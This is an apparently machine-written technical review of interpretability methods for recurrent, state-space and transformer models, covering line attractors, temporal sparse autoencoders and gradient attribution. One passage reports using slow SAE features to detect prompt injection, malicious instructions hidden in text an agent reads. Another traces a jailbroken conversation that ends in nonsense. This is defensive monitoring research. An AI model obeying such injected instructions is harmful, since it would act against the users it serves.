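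Researchers can study a graded memory by looking for states that the network keeps unchanged when it reads nothing informative. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues looked for such states in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative, in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019). They trained four kinds of network, including the LSTM and the plain recurrent network, on each of three datasets, the largest containing 500,000 Yelp reviews. Their main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp, and they report similar results for the others.

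They first applied principal component analysis to the hidden states from 1,000 test reviews. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance. The states of untrained networks were spread over many more directions, so training had produced the simpler structure.

They then searched for fixed points. If $F(h, x)$ is the network's update, a fixed point is a state for which $F(h, 0) \approx h$, where 0 is an input vector of zeros. They started from states that the network visits on real text and adjusted each one to minimise

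$$q = \frac{1}{N}\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of units. They accepted a state when $q$ fell below $10^{-8}$ and found about 500 of them. A zero vector isn't a real word, but the average word vector is very close to zero, and using it instead didn't change the results.

The fixed points lay along a curve, called a line attractor, whose main direction matched the one that the output layer reads. When the network started from a state chosen at random from those it had visited and received no input, it settled near a fixed point within a few steps. On real text, the network kept a running total of sentiment as its position along the curve. Words like "amazing" moved the state towards one end, words like "horrible" moved it towards the other, and neutral words had little effect.

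To find out how long the score lasts, they approximated the update near each fixed point by a linear one. Let $J^{\text{rec}}$ be the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old state, and $J^{\text{inp}}$ the matrix of derivatives with respect to the input. A word $x$ then has this effect on the state $k$ steps later:

$$(J^{\text{rec}})^k J^{\text{inp}}x = \sum_a \lambda_a^k\; r_a\,\big(\ell_a^\top J^{\text{inp}}x\big)$$

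Each term is a mode, a direction $r_a$ in which any displacement is multiplied by $\lambda_a$ at every step. The product $J^{\text{inp}}x$ is the word's immediate effect on the state, and $\ell_a$ selects the part of that effect that lies in the mode. A displacement decays slowly if $\lambda_a$ is near 1, and shrinks to about 0.1% of its size after ten steps if $\lambda_a = 0.5$. The time constant $1/|\log|\lambda_a||$ is the number of tokens after which about 37% of the effect remains.

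The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100. An average Yelp review is about 175 words long. If each word is one token, the slowest mode retains about 84% of the first word's contribution at the end of the review, the next two retain about 17%, and the others retain less. The direction $r_1$ of the slowest mode also pointed along the line of fixed points, so the network stored sentiment in the mode that decays most slowly.

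This result connects an internal state with earlier inputs more directly than a unit plot does, because the formula estimates how much each word adds to the final score. But the formula is an approximation around one fixed point, and each word's effect in it is independent of the others, so it can't explain how "not" changes the effect of "good". Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested how well the linear update predicts the next state and found small errors, but these could accumulate over a whole review. They also considered only the slowest mode and acknowledge that others probably contribute.

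*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studies how modifiers change the effect of later words, using a toy task in which "extremely" strengthens only the next word and "not" reverses the sentiment of words in the next four steps. A trained GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, again had a line attractor, with one mode whose eigenvalue was close to 1, so it decayed slowly. Near the states that followed "extremely" and "not", the network also had modes that decayed quickly, which the paper links to the short life of each modifier. The slow mode can thus store the sentiment score while the faster modes store, for a few steps, how to interpret the next words.

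A line is enough for two classes. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) summarises earlier findings that with $N$ classes the attractors form a simplex of $N - 1$ dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes. One would expect $N - 1$ dimensions because only the differences between logits matter, and $N$ logits have $N - 1$ independent differences.

In a state-space model, half of this analysis needs no extra work because the update is already linear. Multiplying the recorded $A_t$ over a stretch of text shows how much of the old state survived it. In Gated DeltaNet, the product of the gates $\alpha_t$ gives an upper limit, because later tokens with similar keys can erase more. These products don't measure what the state contains. A language model must track far more than one score, so a picture in two or three dimensions is unlikely to be enough.

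### Learning features from language-model activations

For language models, researchers usually analyse the activation vector that passes from one layer to the next, with one vector for each token. From here on, $x_t$ stands for that vector at token $t$. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites it as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x_t + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x_t = W_{\text{dec}}f_t + b_{\text{dec}}$$

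Here $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f_t$ to zero. A typical SAE has 16,384 features and uses about 20 of them per token. Training makes $\hat x_t$ as close to $x_t$ as possible. To find out what a feature responds to, a person or another language model reads the passages where it is most active and writes a description, such as "legal language".

An ordinary SAE processes each token separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this conflicts with how activations behave. They measured the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each position, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary across texts. It rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant for an artificial signal whose statistics don't change over time. Activations late in a text therefore hold more distinct information than early ones, as expected if the model collects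 information as it processes the text.

They also tested how much of $x_t$ can be reconstructed from a weighted sum of earlier activations. With 500 tokens of context, the sum explained up to 80% of the variance. Some of this would be expected by chance, because 500 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the width of the language model Gemma-2-2B, would capture about 22% of a random vector's squared length. The weights are also chosen using $x_t$ itself, so a forecast made before the token arrived would explain less. Even so, the overlap with earlier activations is large.

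The SAE's training loss is a sum over tokens, with no term that links one token to another, so shuffling the tokens would not change it. Lubana and colleagues prove that, in statistical terms, this amounts to assuming that the features at different tokens are independent and follow the same distribution:

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

where $z_t$ is the list of feature activations at token $t$. The number of active features should then be about the same at token 5 as at token 500, although the activations at token 500 vary in more ways. When the SAE has too few features to spend, it may describe two nearly identical activations with different sets of features. A plot of those features would show a sudden change where the model's activations changed smoothly.

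Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

The columns of $D$ are the feature directions. An attention layer computes $z_{p,t}$ from the earlier activations, and an ordinary SAE step then describes what is left as $z_{n,t}$. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\lVert x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(z_{n,t})$$

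where $\mathcal{R}$ penalises the use of many features and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Only the novel part has to be sparse, and the method assumes independence across tokens only for that part.

On Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs, explaining 73% to 79% of the variance depending on the type of text. The researchers also split the activations into slow and fast components with equal energy and compared these with the method's predictable and novel parts. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow component and 0.18 with the fast one, while the novel part scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.35 and 0.54, so they mostly described fast changes. In 50 synthetic stories with marked events, the predictable part was much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for tokens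 from different events.

Another test used sentences such as "The old man the boat", which means old people crew the boat. Most readers first take "man" as a noun. The predictable part grouped the words in a way that fits "man" as a verb, while the ordinary SAE features suggested the misleading noun reading.

How much the predictable part contributes depends on the measure. It made up 74% to 81% of the length of the reconstruction but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance on its own, against 64% to 66% for the novel part. Anything common to all tokens adds to the length but not to the variance. The added attention layer may also find structure that the language model doesn't use. According to later work on Persistent SAEs, this layer has about a billion parameters at the dictionary size compared there, which is a lot for a tool meant to explain a model with about two billion.

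### Features that change slowly

A simpler approach is to keep the SAE and reward some of its features for staying stable. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the observation that the topic of a text usually changes slowly while its grammar changes from word to word. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and train them to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, while the remaining 80% supply the missing detail. An extra loss compares the high-level features $z_t^{(i)}$ of text $i$ with those of the token before:

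$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)} + \dots$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, which measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, $N$ is the number of token pairs in a batch, and the dots stand for the same term with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. The loss is low when a token's features resemble those of its predecessor more than those of tokens from other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the loss could be low even if the features never changed.

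On Gemma-2-2B, the Temporal SAE reconstructed activations about as well as two ordinary SAEs, explaining 75% of the variance compared with their 75% and 76%, and its features were better at identifying the subject of a question. But when Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier token instead of the previous one, accuracy at recognising which question a token came from rose by 0.11 and accuracy at identifying parts of speech fell by 0.10. Making half of all features high-level had a similar effect. A user therefore has to decide before training whether context or grammar matters more.

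Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training determine how slow each feature should be. They first measured how long the features of ordinary SAEs persist. Let $p_j^{(t)}$ be the size of the activation at token $t$ along the direction of feature $j$. Its persistence after $\tau$ tokens is

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t+\tau)}\mid j\text{ active at }t] - \mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)}]}{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)}\mid j\text{ active at }t] - \mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)}]}$$

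If a feature's average activation is 1 and its activation falls from 5 when it turns on to 2 after 100 tokens, its persistence is 0.25, because it started 4 above average and is now 1 above. Persistence fell more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents, and the rate of decline varied widely between features. Ordinary SAE features can therefore persist, even though their training doesn't reward persistence.

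This doesn't show that the model carried the information throughout. An article about cars keeps using words about cars, which can activate the same feature again. Mixing sentences from different documents removes those words along with the context, so the comparison can't separate memory from repetition. Splicing unrelated texts together is a better test, and Bhalla and colleagues observed some features that stayed active after the subject changed.

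A Persistent SAE gives every feature a state $h_j$ of its own, which it updates from the feature's activation $a_j$ at each token:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

The decoder reconstructs the model's activation from these states. Each feature has one learned number $\lambda_j$, between 0 and 0.999, that sets how fast its state decays. At 0.5 the state halves with every token, and at 0.99 it takes 69 tokens to halve. Most features decayed quickly, and a small group decayed slowly. Faster features were relatively more active on nouns, and slower ones on punctuation and conjunctions.

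Luo and colleagues compared their method with Temporal SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The table shows their smoothness results and the original ones. Smoothness is based on a feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, so lower values mean smoother features.

| Features | Pythia, original test | Pythia, re-run | Gemma, original test | Gemma, re-run |
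|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE, high-level 20% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Temporal SAE, low-level 80% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest 1% | – | 0.05 | – | 0.03 |
| Persistent SAE, fastest 50% | – | 0.20 | – | 0.18 |

The Gemma results agree, but on Pythia the re-run reversed the order, with the features meant to be smooth jumping more than the others. The separation that Temporal SAEs are designed to produce may therefore depend on details of training. The low values for Persistent SAEs are less impressive than they look, because the averaging in the formula automatically makes slow features smooth, and the slowest 1% is much more selective than a fixed 20%. Over all features, the difference was small (0.12 against 0.13 on Gemma).

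Persistent SAEs explained 73% of the variance on Gemma, as much as the best ordinary SAE in the comparison, but their slow features are less clear than their fast ones. When a language model described features and then used the descriptions to predict where they would be active, it scored 0.89 for the fast features and 0.79 for the slow ones. Because $\lambda_j$ is fixed, a slow feature also can't switch off at a closing quotation mark after staying on for 230 characters, as the quote cell of 2015 could. It barely reacts to a single token, since with $\lambda_j = 0.99$ one activation of 10 raises the state by only 0.1.

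The researchers also tested whether the features could help detect prompt injection, malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. Gemma read transcripts of another model's work, and a simple classifier learned to detect injections from the features at the end of the untrusted text. Up to 350 tokens later, the classifier still worked better with slow features than with fast ones, for which its performance fell towards chance. Some of this persistence comes from the SAE itself. At the highest allowed $\lambda_j$, its state keeps about 70% of its value over 350 tokens even if Gemma's activations no longer carry any of the information. However, pushing Gemma's own activation along the slow features' directions changed its answer about whether an injection had occurred, and did so more than pushing along ordinary SAE directions. Because Gemma was only monitoring the transcripts,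 the test doesn't show why the original agent acted as it did.

### One set of features for a whole turn

Long conversations create a practical problem for all these methods, because every token adds another list of features. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, use one list per turn, where a turn is a single message from the user or the assistant. They average the activations over the turn's tokens $T$ and train an ordinary SAE on the result:

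$$\bar x = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}x_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \bar x - \hat{\bar x}\rVert^2$$

Averaging over a turn removes what varies from word to word and keeps what many tokens share, such as topic or tone. In one conversation, the assistant claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the right answer is 88. The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the strongest per-token features concerned only digits and numerical reasoning. Der and colleagues chose this example by hand, but they also ran larger comparisons on 2,000 turns.

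The results depended on the task. When a language model had to use a list of features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 95.0% of the time with the strongest per-token features and 73.9% with turn-averaged ones. When it had to choose the list that described a turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged list in 87.9% of comparisons on average. That preference is somewhat fragile. One way of prompting the model lowered the rate to 49.1%, about chance level, though the model still favoured the turn-averaged features with three other prompts.

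The method loses the detail of individual tokens and any record of when something happened within the turn. Its error on averaged activations was 0.097 of their squared length, but on single tokens it was 1.799, worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. A nested version trains half of the features on averages and all of them together on single tokens. Its error was 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on single tokens, the latter close to a per-token SAE's 0.162. A turn's average also includes activations from its last words, so it can't show what the model had available halfway through writing that turn.

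The main attraction is a smaller attribution graph. In such a graph, each node is a feature in some layer, and each edge estimates how much one feature affects another. For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, with four layers and 128 features at each point, per-token features give about 128,000 nodes and turn-averaged ones about 5,000. The weight of an edge from feature $A$ to feature $B$ is

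$$W_{A\to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t\in T_A}\alpha_{A,t}\,(\hat d_A\cdot g_t)$$

Here $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the activation of $A$ at token $t$, $\hat d_A$ is the direction of $A$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of $B$'s average input with respect to the model's activation at token $t$. For a turn-averaged feature, $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the same at every token in the turn.

To test whether the graphs identify the right earlier text, the researchers wrote a system prompt of 12 paragraphs and eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. Compared with a neutral question, every question raised the relevant paragraph's share of the attribution, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For a multiplication problem, the mathematics paragraph's share rose from 6.2% to 7.0%. Per-token features gave almost the same increases, so averaging made the graph smaller but no more precise.

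In a second case, the assistant went from refusing a request to producing repetitive nonsense over 14 turns. The turn-averaged graph linked the nonsense to a feature for jailbreak attempts, and that feature to earlier ones about nuclear weapons and AI safety. The per-token graph linked it to features for chemical names and JSON, a data format, which made no sense as causes. But a more readable graph can be less faithful to the model's computation. In tests on 300 other conversations, per-token graphs accounted for more of that computation than turn-averaged ones. Their edge weights also better predicted the relative size of the effects when the researchers pushed activations along a feature's direction.

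### Presence, use and origin

Suppose a user says she is moving to Lisbon, talks about Portuguese food for a while, and then asks for 12 times 7. A feature for Portugal may still be active just before the model writes "84". It would show up in a plot, and a classifier could read it from the activations, but the answer would be the same without it. Finding a feature in the activations therefore doesn't show that the prediction uses it. Testing that requires changing the state, for example by replacing it with the state from another conversation, and checking whether the answer changes.

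The plot doesn't show what activated the feature either. "Lisbon", the names of the dishes, or the model's own earlier replies may have done so. Removing "Lisbon" might leave the feature just as strong if the other words are enough to activate it. The final position on the line attractor is ambiguous in the same way, because a score of +2 could come from two positive words or from five positive and three negative ones.

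Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, treat presence and use as separate problems. Their SAE learns patterns from models that read 48 hours of intensive-care records. Each pattern involves a few measurements and up to four time windows of the form

$$g(t) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

with a centre $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$. An example might be falling blood pressure and rising lactate around hour 30. After learning the patterns, the researchers freeze them and train a second component to select those from which the model's prediction can be reproduced. On four of the five models they tested, removing the records that this method ranked highest changed the prediction more than removing those chosen by any competing method.

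If a plot of a hybrid model's activations doesn't show a piece of information, that is also only weak evidence that the model isn't storing it. A Gated DeltaNet layer holds its memory in the matrix $S_t$ but passes on only $S_t^\top q_t$, the part that matches the current query. Someone who examines activations between layers could find no trace of a phone number for thousands of tokens, then see it appear when the user asks for it. The number was in the matrix the whole time, but finding it earlier would have required examining or changing the matrix itself.

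## Following gradients back through time

Differentiating the chosen output with respect to each earlier input takes the least computation of any way to link a prediction to those inputs. Backpropagation, which training already uses, computes all these derivatives in one pass from the output back to the start of the sequence. For a document of 10,000 tokens, removing each token in turn would take 10,000 runs of the model, while the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass. In one example from *Jacobian Scopes*, run on a single graphics card, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds.

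A language model represents each token as a vector, called an embedding, so the derivative for one token is also a vector. The length of this derivative gives an unsigned sensitivity score. Its dot product with the embedding gives a signed score, called gradient times input.

### Why the gradient shrinks

In a recurrent network, an early input can reach the output $S$ only through every later state. By the chain rule, its gradient is a product with one factor for each step:

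$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T}\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

In a plain recurrent network, each factor $\partial h_k/\partial h_{k-1}$ is the matrix $U$ with its rows scaled by $1 - h_k^2$, the slope of tanh. That slope is at most 1 and falls towards zero as a unit approaches −1 or 1. Over 50 steps, a gradient multiplied by 0.8 at each step shrinks to about 0.00001 of its original size, and one multiplied by 1.1 grows 117-fold. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) credit a 1994 paper by Bengio and colleagues with describing both the shrinking and the growth. Their 2012 paper is about training, but the same product of factors also determines the attribution scores.

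The LSTM was designed to prevent this. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes its remedy as connections from one step to the next with a fixed weight of one. In an LSTM with forget gates, that weight is $f_k$ instead. If the gates keep their values, the effect of the cell state at step $t$ on the last hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t} = o_T\odot\big(1-\tanh^2(c_T)\big)\odot\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k$$

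The same product of forget gates determines how much of an early input remains in the cell, so memory and gradient fade together. After 50 steps, the product is about 0.005 with gates at 0.9 and about 0.6 with gates at 0.99.

In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) derive a formula in which the gradient shrinks much faster, because it is multiplied by $o_k(1-\tanh^2(c_k))$ as well as $f_k$ at every step. But the cell state passes from step to step without going through the output gate, so this extra factor belongs only at the end. With an output gate of 0.5, a tanh slope of 0.8 and a forget gate of 0.99, their formula leaves about $10^{-20}$ of the gradient after 50 steps, while the formula above leaves 0.24.

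The full gradient also includes each input's effect on later gates, but it can understate that effect when a gate is almost fully open. The slope of a gate is $f(1-f)$, which is 0.25 when the gate is at 0.5 but only 0.01 at 0.99. Suppose a word keeps a forget gate open that would otherwise have closed. Removing the word would erase the cell, yet the word's gradient through the gate is close to zero because a small change in the word hardly moves the gate.

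State-space models behave similarly. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove that when every entry of the diagonal matrix $A_t$ lies between 0 and 1, the influence of input $s$ on output $t$ has an upper bound that falls exponentially with distance:

$$\left|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s}\right| = O\big(e^{-\kappa(t-s)}\big), \qquad \kappa = \Theta\big(\log(1/A_{\max})\big)$$

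$A_{\max}$ is the largest entry of any $A_t$. Exponential decay can be fast or slow, depending on the rate. Over 1,000 tokens, an entry of 0.99 at every step reduces the influence to 0.00004 of its original size, while an entry of 0.999 reduces it only to 0.37. In Mamba models of several sizes, Wang and colleagues found that the logarithm of the influence fell roughly linearly with distance, both before and during training.

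Softmax attention has no such decline built in. With the weights held fixed, the derivative of the output $y_t$ with respect to the value $v_s$ is the weight $a_{ts}$, however far apart the two tokens are. In a hybrid model, the gradient can reach an early token through an attention layer even if it has almost vanished in the recurrent layers.

### Forgotten inputs and missed inputs

A low score for an early input can mean that the model didn't retain it, or that the gradient doesn't reflect its influence. Ismail and colleagues tested LSTMs on synthetic data where they knew which inputs mattered. Each series had 100 steps and 100 features of random noise. They added 1 to every value in a block of features and steps for one class, and subtracted 1 for the other. The block covered the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30.

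They compared the absolute gradients $R$ with the series using weighted Jaccard similarity:

$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}$$

The table shows each network's accuracy, followed by this overlap score.

| Network | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 50.7%, 0.000 | 53.2%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.013 |
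| LSTM with self-attention | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

The paper treats the blank map for early blocks as a failure of the gradient, but the LSTM was only 53.4% accurate there, where guessing would give 50%. It had hardly learned to use those blocks, so a blank map may be correct. The middle block is better evidence that the gradient fails. The LSTM reached 98.6% accuracy there and must have used the block, since everything else was noise, yet the overlap was still 0.000.

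The overlap score includes the noise in $|x_i|$, so even a map that is 1 throughout an early block spanning all the features, and 0 elsewhere, would score only about 0.23. The score also depends on the size of the gradients. A map that marks the right block with values of 0.0001 scores 0.000 too, so a score of 0.000 can't distinguish a faint map from a wrong one.

A test on brain scans gives better evidence that the gradient can highlight the wrong inputs. The network had to identify which task a person was performing from a recording of the task followed by a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70% of the readings in the top tenth of the LSTM's gradients came from that period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the readings chosen by a network with input-cell attention lowered it by 6%. The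 other network therefore identified the readings the LSTM relied on better than the LSTM's own gradient did. The gradient may still have measured sensitivity correctly, because the final state responds strongly to the latest inputs even when they contain nothing useful.

Input-cell attention, the remedy that Ismail and colleagues propose, gives the cell access to all the inputs so far. At step $t$ it puts them into a matrix $X_t$, with one row per step, and computes

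$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\tanh(W_1X_t^\top)\big), \qquad M_t = A_tX_t$$

Here $A_t$ contains attention weights, unlike Mamba's $A_t$. The LSTM reads $M_t$ in place of $x_t$, so the gradient has a direct route from the last step to every input. However, this method requires training a different network, so it can't explain an LSTM that is already in use. The new network also retains more information, as its 100% accuracy on early blocks shows.

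To tell whether an existing model has forgotten an early segment or the gradient has failed to show its influence, one can replace the segment with one from the other class, leave the rest of the series unchanged, and run the model again. If the prediction changes, the model used the segment and the gradient failed to show it. If not, one can move the segment to the end of the series. If the prediction changes only there, this suggests that the model recognises the signal but loses it over distance. No change in either position suggests that the model never learned to use the signal, or that the rest of the series contains the same information.

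Wang and colleagues ran tests of this kind. They hid a statement in a long document and asked the model to retrieve it. Mamba-Codestral-7B was more accurate when the statement was near the end, while the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a transformer, hardly depended on its position. They also trained small models to classify images presented as sequences of 1,024 pixels, then replaced some of the pixels with noise:

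| Model | No noise | First 96 pixels | Last 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 64.7% | 9.8% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 37.0% | 43.1% |

With ten classes, 9.8% is about what guessing would give, so Mamba's small gradients for early inputs match its behaviour. The early pixels were useful, since noise there reduced the transformer's accuracy more than noise at the end did. The test doesn't show whether Mamba stored information about the early pixels and later lost it, or stored little about them in the first place.

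### Integrated gradients on a sequence

The gradient describes only small changes around the real input. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the function $\log(1+e^z)$, which is almost flat when $z$ is very negative. At $z = -5$ its slope is 0.0067, so extrapolating from that slope gives an increase of about 0.05 when $z$ rises by 8, while the actual increase is 3.04.

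Integrated gradients can register such a change, because its scores add up to the difference in output between the reference and the real input. But it can still assign those scores to the wrong time steps. In a gated network, the gate values change along the path from the reference to the real input. Suppose the forget gates are at 0.99 for a blank reference series and 0.8 for the real one. Over 50 steps, the fraction of the gradient that reaches an early input falls from 0.6 at the start of the path to 0.00001 at the end. Most of that input's score then comes from artificial series for which the network retains early inputs far better than it does for the real series.

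Jang and colleagues raise two further objections to a path that starts from zero. First, it scales all the readings together. A heart rate of 80, 80 and 120 in successive hours becomes 40, 40 and 60 halfway along, so the last reading is still 50% higher than the others. No series on the path removes only the jump and keeps the normal readings, so the method can't show how the model would respond without the jump. Second, the scaled series may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the gradients there unreliable. This problem is less serious if the data are standardised so that zero is the average, because the halfway series is then just a flatter version of the real one.

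### How TIMING changes the path

Their method, TIMING, keeps some segments at their real values and scales the rest. Let $M$ contain 1 for each reading to be scaled and 0 for each reading to be kept. The score of feature $d$ at time $t$ under one such mask is

$$x_{t,d}\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,d}}\Big(\alpha\,(M\odot x)+(1-M)\odot x\Big)\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the probability of the predicted class. TIMING averages this over random masks that scale the reading in question. To avoid a separate path for every mask, the algorithm draws a new mask at each point along a single path:

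1. Multiply the whole series by $\alpha$, which rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps.
2. Choose $n$ random segments, each covering one feature for a random length of time, and restore their real values.
3. Compute the gradient for this mixed series, and discard it for the restored readings.
4. After the last step, divide each reading's total gradient by the number of steps in which it was scaled, and multiply by the reading.

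By default, the method uses 50 segments of 10 to 48 time steps. The paper's pseudocode counts a restored reading separately for each segment that covers it, which on the paper's intensive-care data would make the divisor in step 4 negative for readings near the middle of the series. An implementation should count the reading once per step, however many segments cover it.

TIMING's scores no longer add up to the output difference. For $F = x_1x_2$ with both inputs at 1, integrated gradients from zero gives each input 0.5. If TIMING holds $x_2$ at 1 while it scales $x_1$, the score of $x_1$ is 1. If it holds the other input at 1 half the time, each input gets 0.75, for a total of 1.5 when the output is 1, so the scores can rank inputs but aren't shares of the prediction.

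Jang and colleagues compared TIMING with 13 other methods on two synthetic and six real datasets, mainly using a GRU with 200 hidden units. They removed the highest-ranked readings one at a time and added up the resulting changes in the prediction, so a higher total is better. The table compares TIMING with integrated gradients (IG) on the real datasets, with removed readings set either to zero or to the feature's average.

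| Dataset and task | Steps × features | IG, zero | TIMING, zero | IG, average | TIMING, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, death in hospital | 48 × 32 | 0.549 | 0.597 | 0.243 | 0.250 |
| PAM, physical activity | 600 × 17 | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Boiler, valve faults | 36 × 20 | 0.752 | 1.578 | 0.759 | 1.259 |
| Epilepsy, seizures | 178 × 1 | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.057 |
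| Wafer, manufacturing faults | 152 × 1 | 0.500 | 0.674 | 0.500 | 0.674 |
| Freezer, which of two freezers | 301 × 1 | 0.405 | 0.409 | 0.405 | 0.409 |

The improvement is large for Boiler and Wafer and small elsewhere. On Freezer, the difference is 0.004, with standard errors of about 0.11. Setting readings to zero also favours TIMING somewhat, because its path scales them towards zero. On MIMIC-III, its advantage over integrated gradients falls from 8.7% to about 3% when the test replaces readings with averages instead of zeros.

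In a separate comparison on MIMIC-III, integrated gradients scored 0.342, a version that keeps random single readings scored at most 0.354, and TIMING scored 0.366. About half of TIMING's modest gain over integrated gradients therefore comes from keeping whole segments. TIMING takes about 0.04 seconds per patient, so it is quick to try. But these scores combine all time steps, so they don't show whether TIMING finds early signals that plain gradients miss.

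Plain integrated gradients remains the more accessible option. *KnowIt* (Theunissen, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python toolkit that trains LSTMs and other time-series models and applies integrated gradients to them.

### Gradients in language models

For text, the hardest choice is the reference input. A language model that predicts the next token was never trained to treat a sequence of zero vectors as missing text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. Its mask embedding already stands for a missing token, so it makes a natural reference. The model was trained only on the endpoints of the path, though the paper claims that training also covered the states between them. In training, each token is either masked or present, never partly masked.

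*Jacobian Scopes* used a zero reference and found the opposite bias from the LSTM's. Near the start of the path, the gradients were concentrated on the first few tokens and were large enough to dominate the average. The paper attributes these gradients to attention sinks, the tendency of transformers to put a lot of attention on the first tokens regardless of their content. In one example, a small Llama model predicted "liberal" for a person linked to Columbia University. The plain gradient highlighted "Columbia", but integrated gradients obscured it by giving too much weight to the start of the text. Integrated gradients also took about 20 times as much computation.

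The paper then tested six transformers with 1 to 4 billion parameters. It replaced the highest-ranked tokens with zero vectors and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. On passages whose last word depends on distant context, gradient times input clearly beat integrated gradients on four models (for example, 1.12 against 0.69 on Llama 3.2 3B) and roughly tied with it on two Qwen models. On translation with Gemma 3 4B, integrated gradients was the best method tested, so the bias doesn't always make its ranking worse.

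The paper's own scores also need only one backward run. For a direction $v$ in the model's final hidden state $y$, the influence of token $t$ is

$$\lVert v^\top J_t\rVert, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}$$

For a single logit, $v$ is that token's row in the output matrix. To explain a change in the whole predicted distribution, Fisher Scope uses the curvature of the distance between the original distribution and a changed one. The gradient of that distance is zero for every token, because the distance is at its minimum when nothing has changed. Fisher Scope therefore takes as $v$ the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the distribution most. It beat gradient times input in all twelve comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.11, even though it doesn't use the correct token.

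Pramanik and colleagues go further with HETA, a method that estimates the curvature of the network itself. For each token, HETA adds a curvature score to the change in the prediction when that token is masked, then multiplies the sum by a measure of attention flow. They tested it on 2,000 texts, each containing an irrelevant story, a relevant science passage and a question. They measured the share of attribution on the passage minus the share on the story. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10, and integrated gradients between −0.41 and −0.28. But HETA's token scores are never negative and the shares add up to one, so the measure as defined can't exceed 1. We therefore can't interpret the size of HETA's advantage. The negative results for integrated gradients would fit a bias towards early tokens, because the story always comes first.

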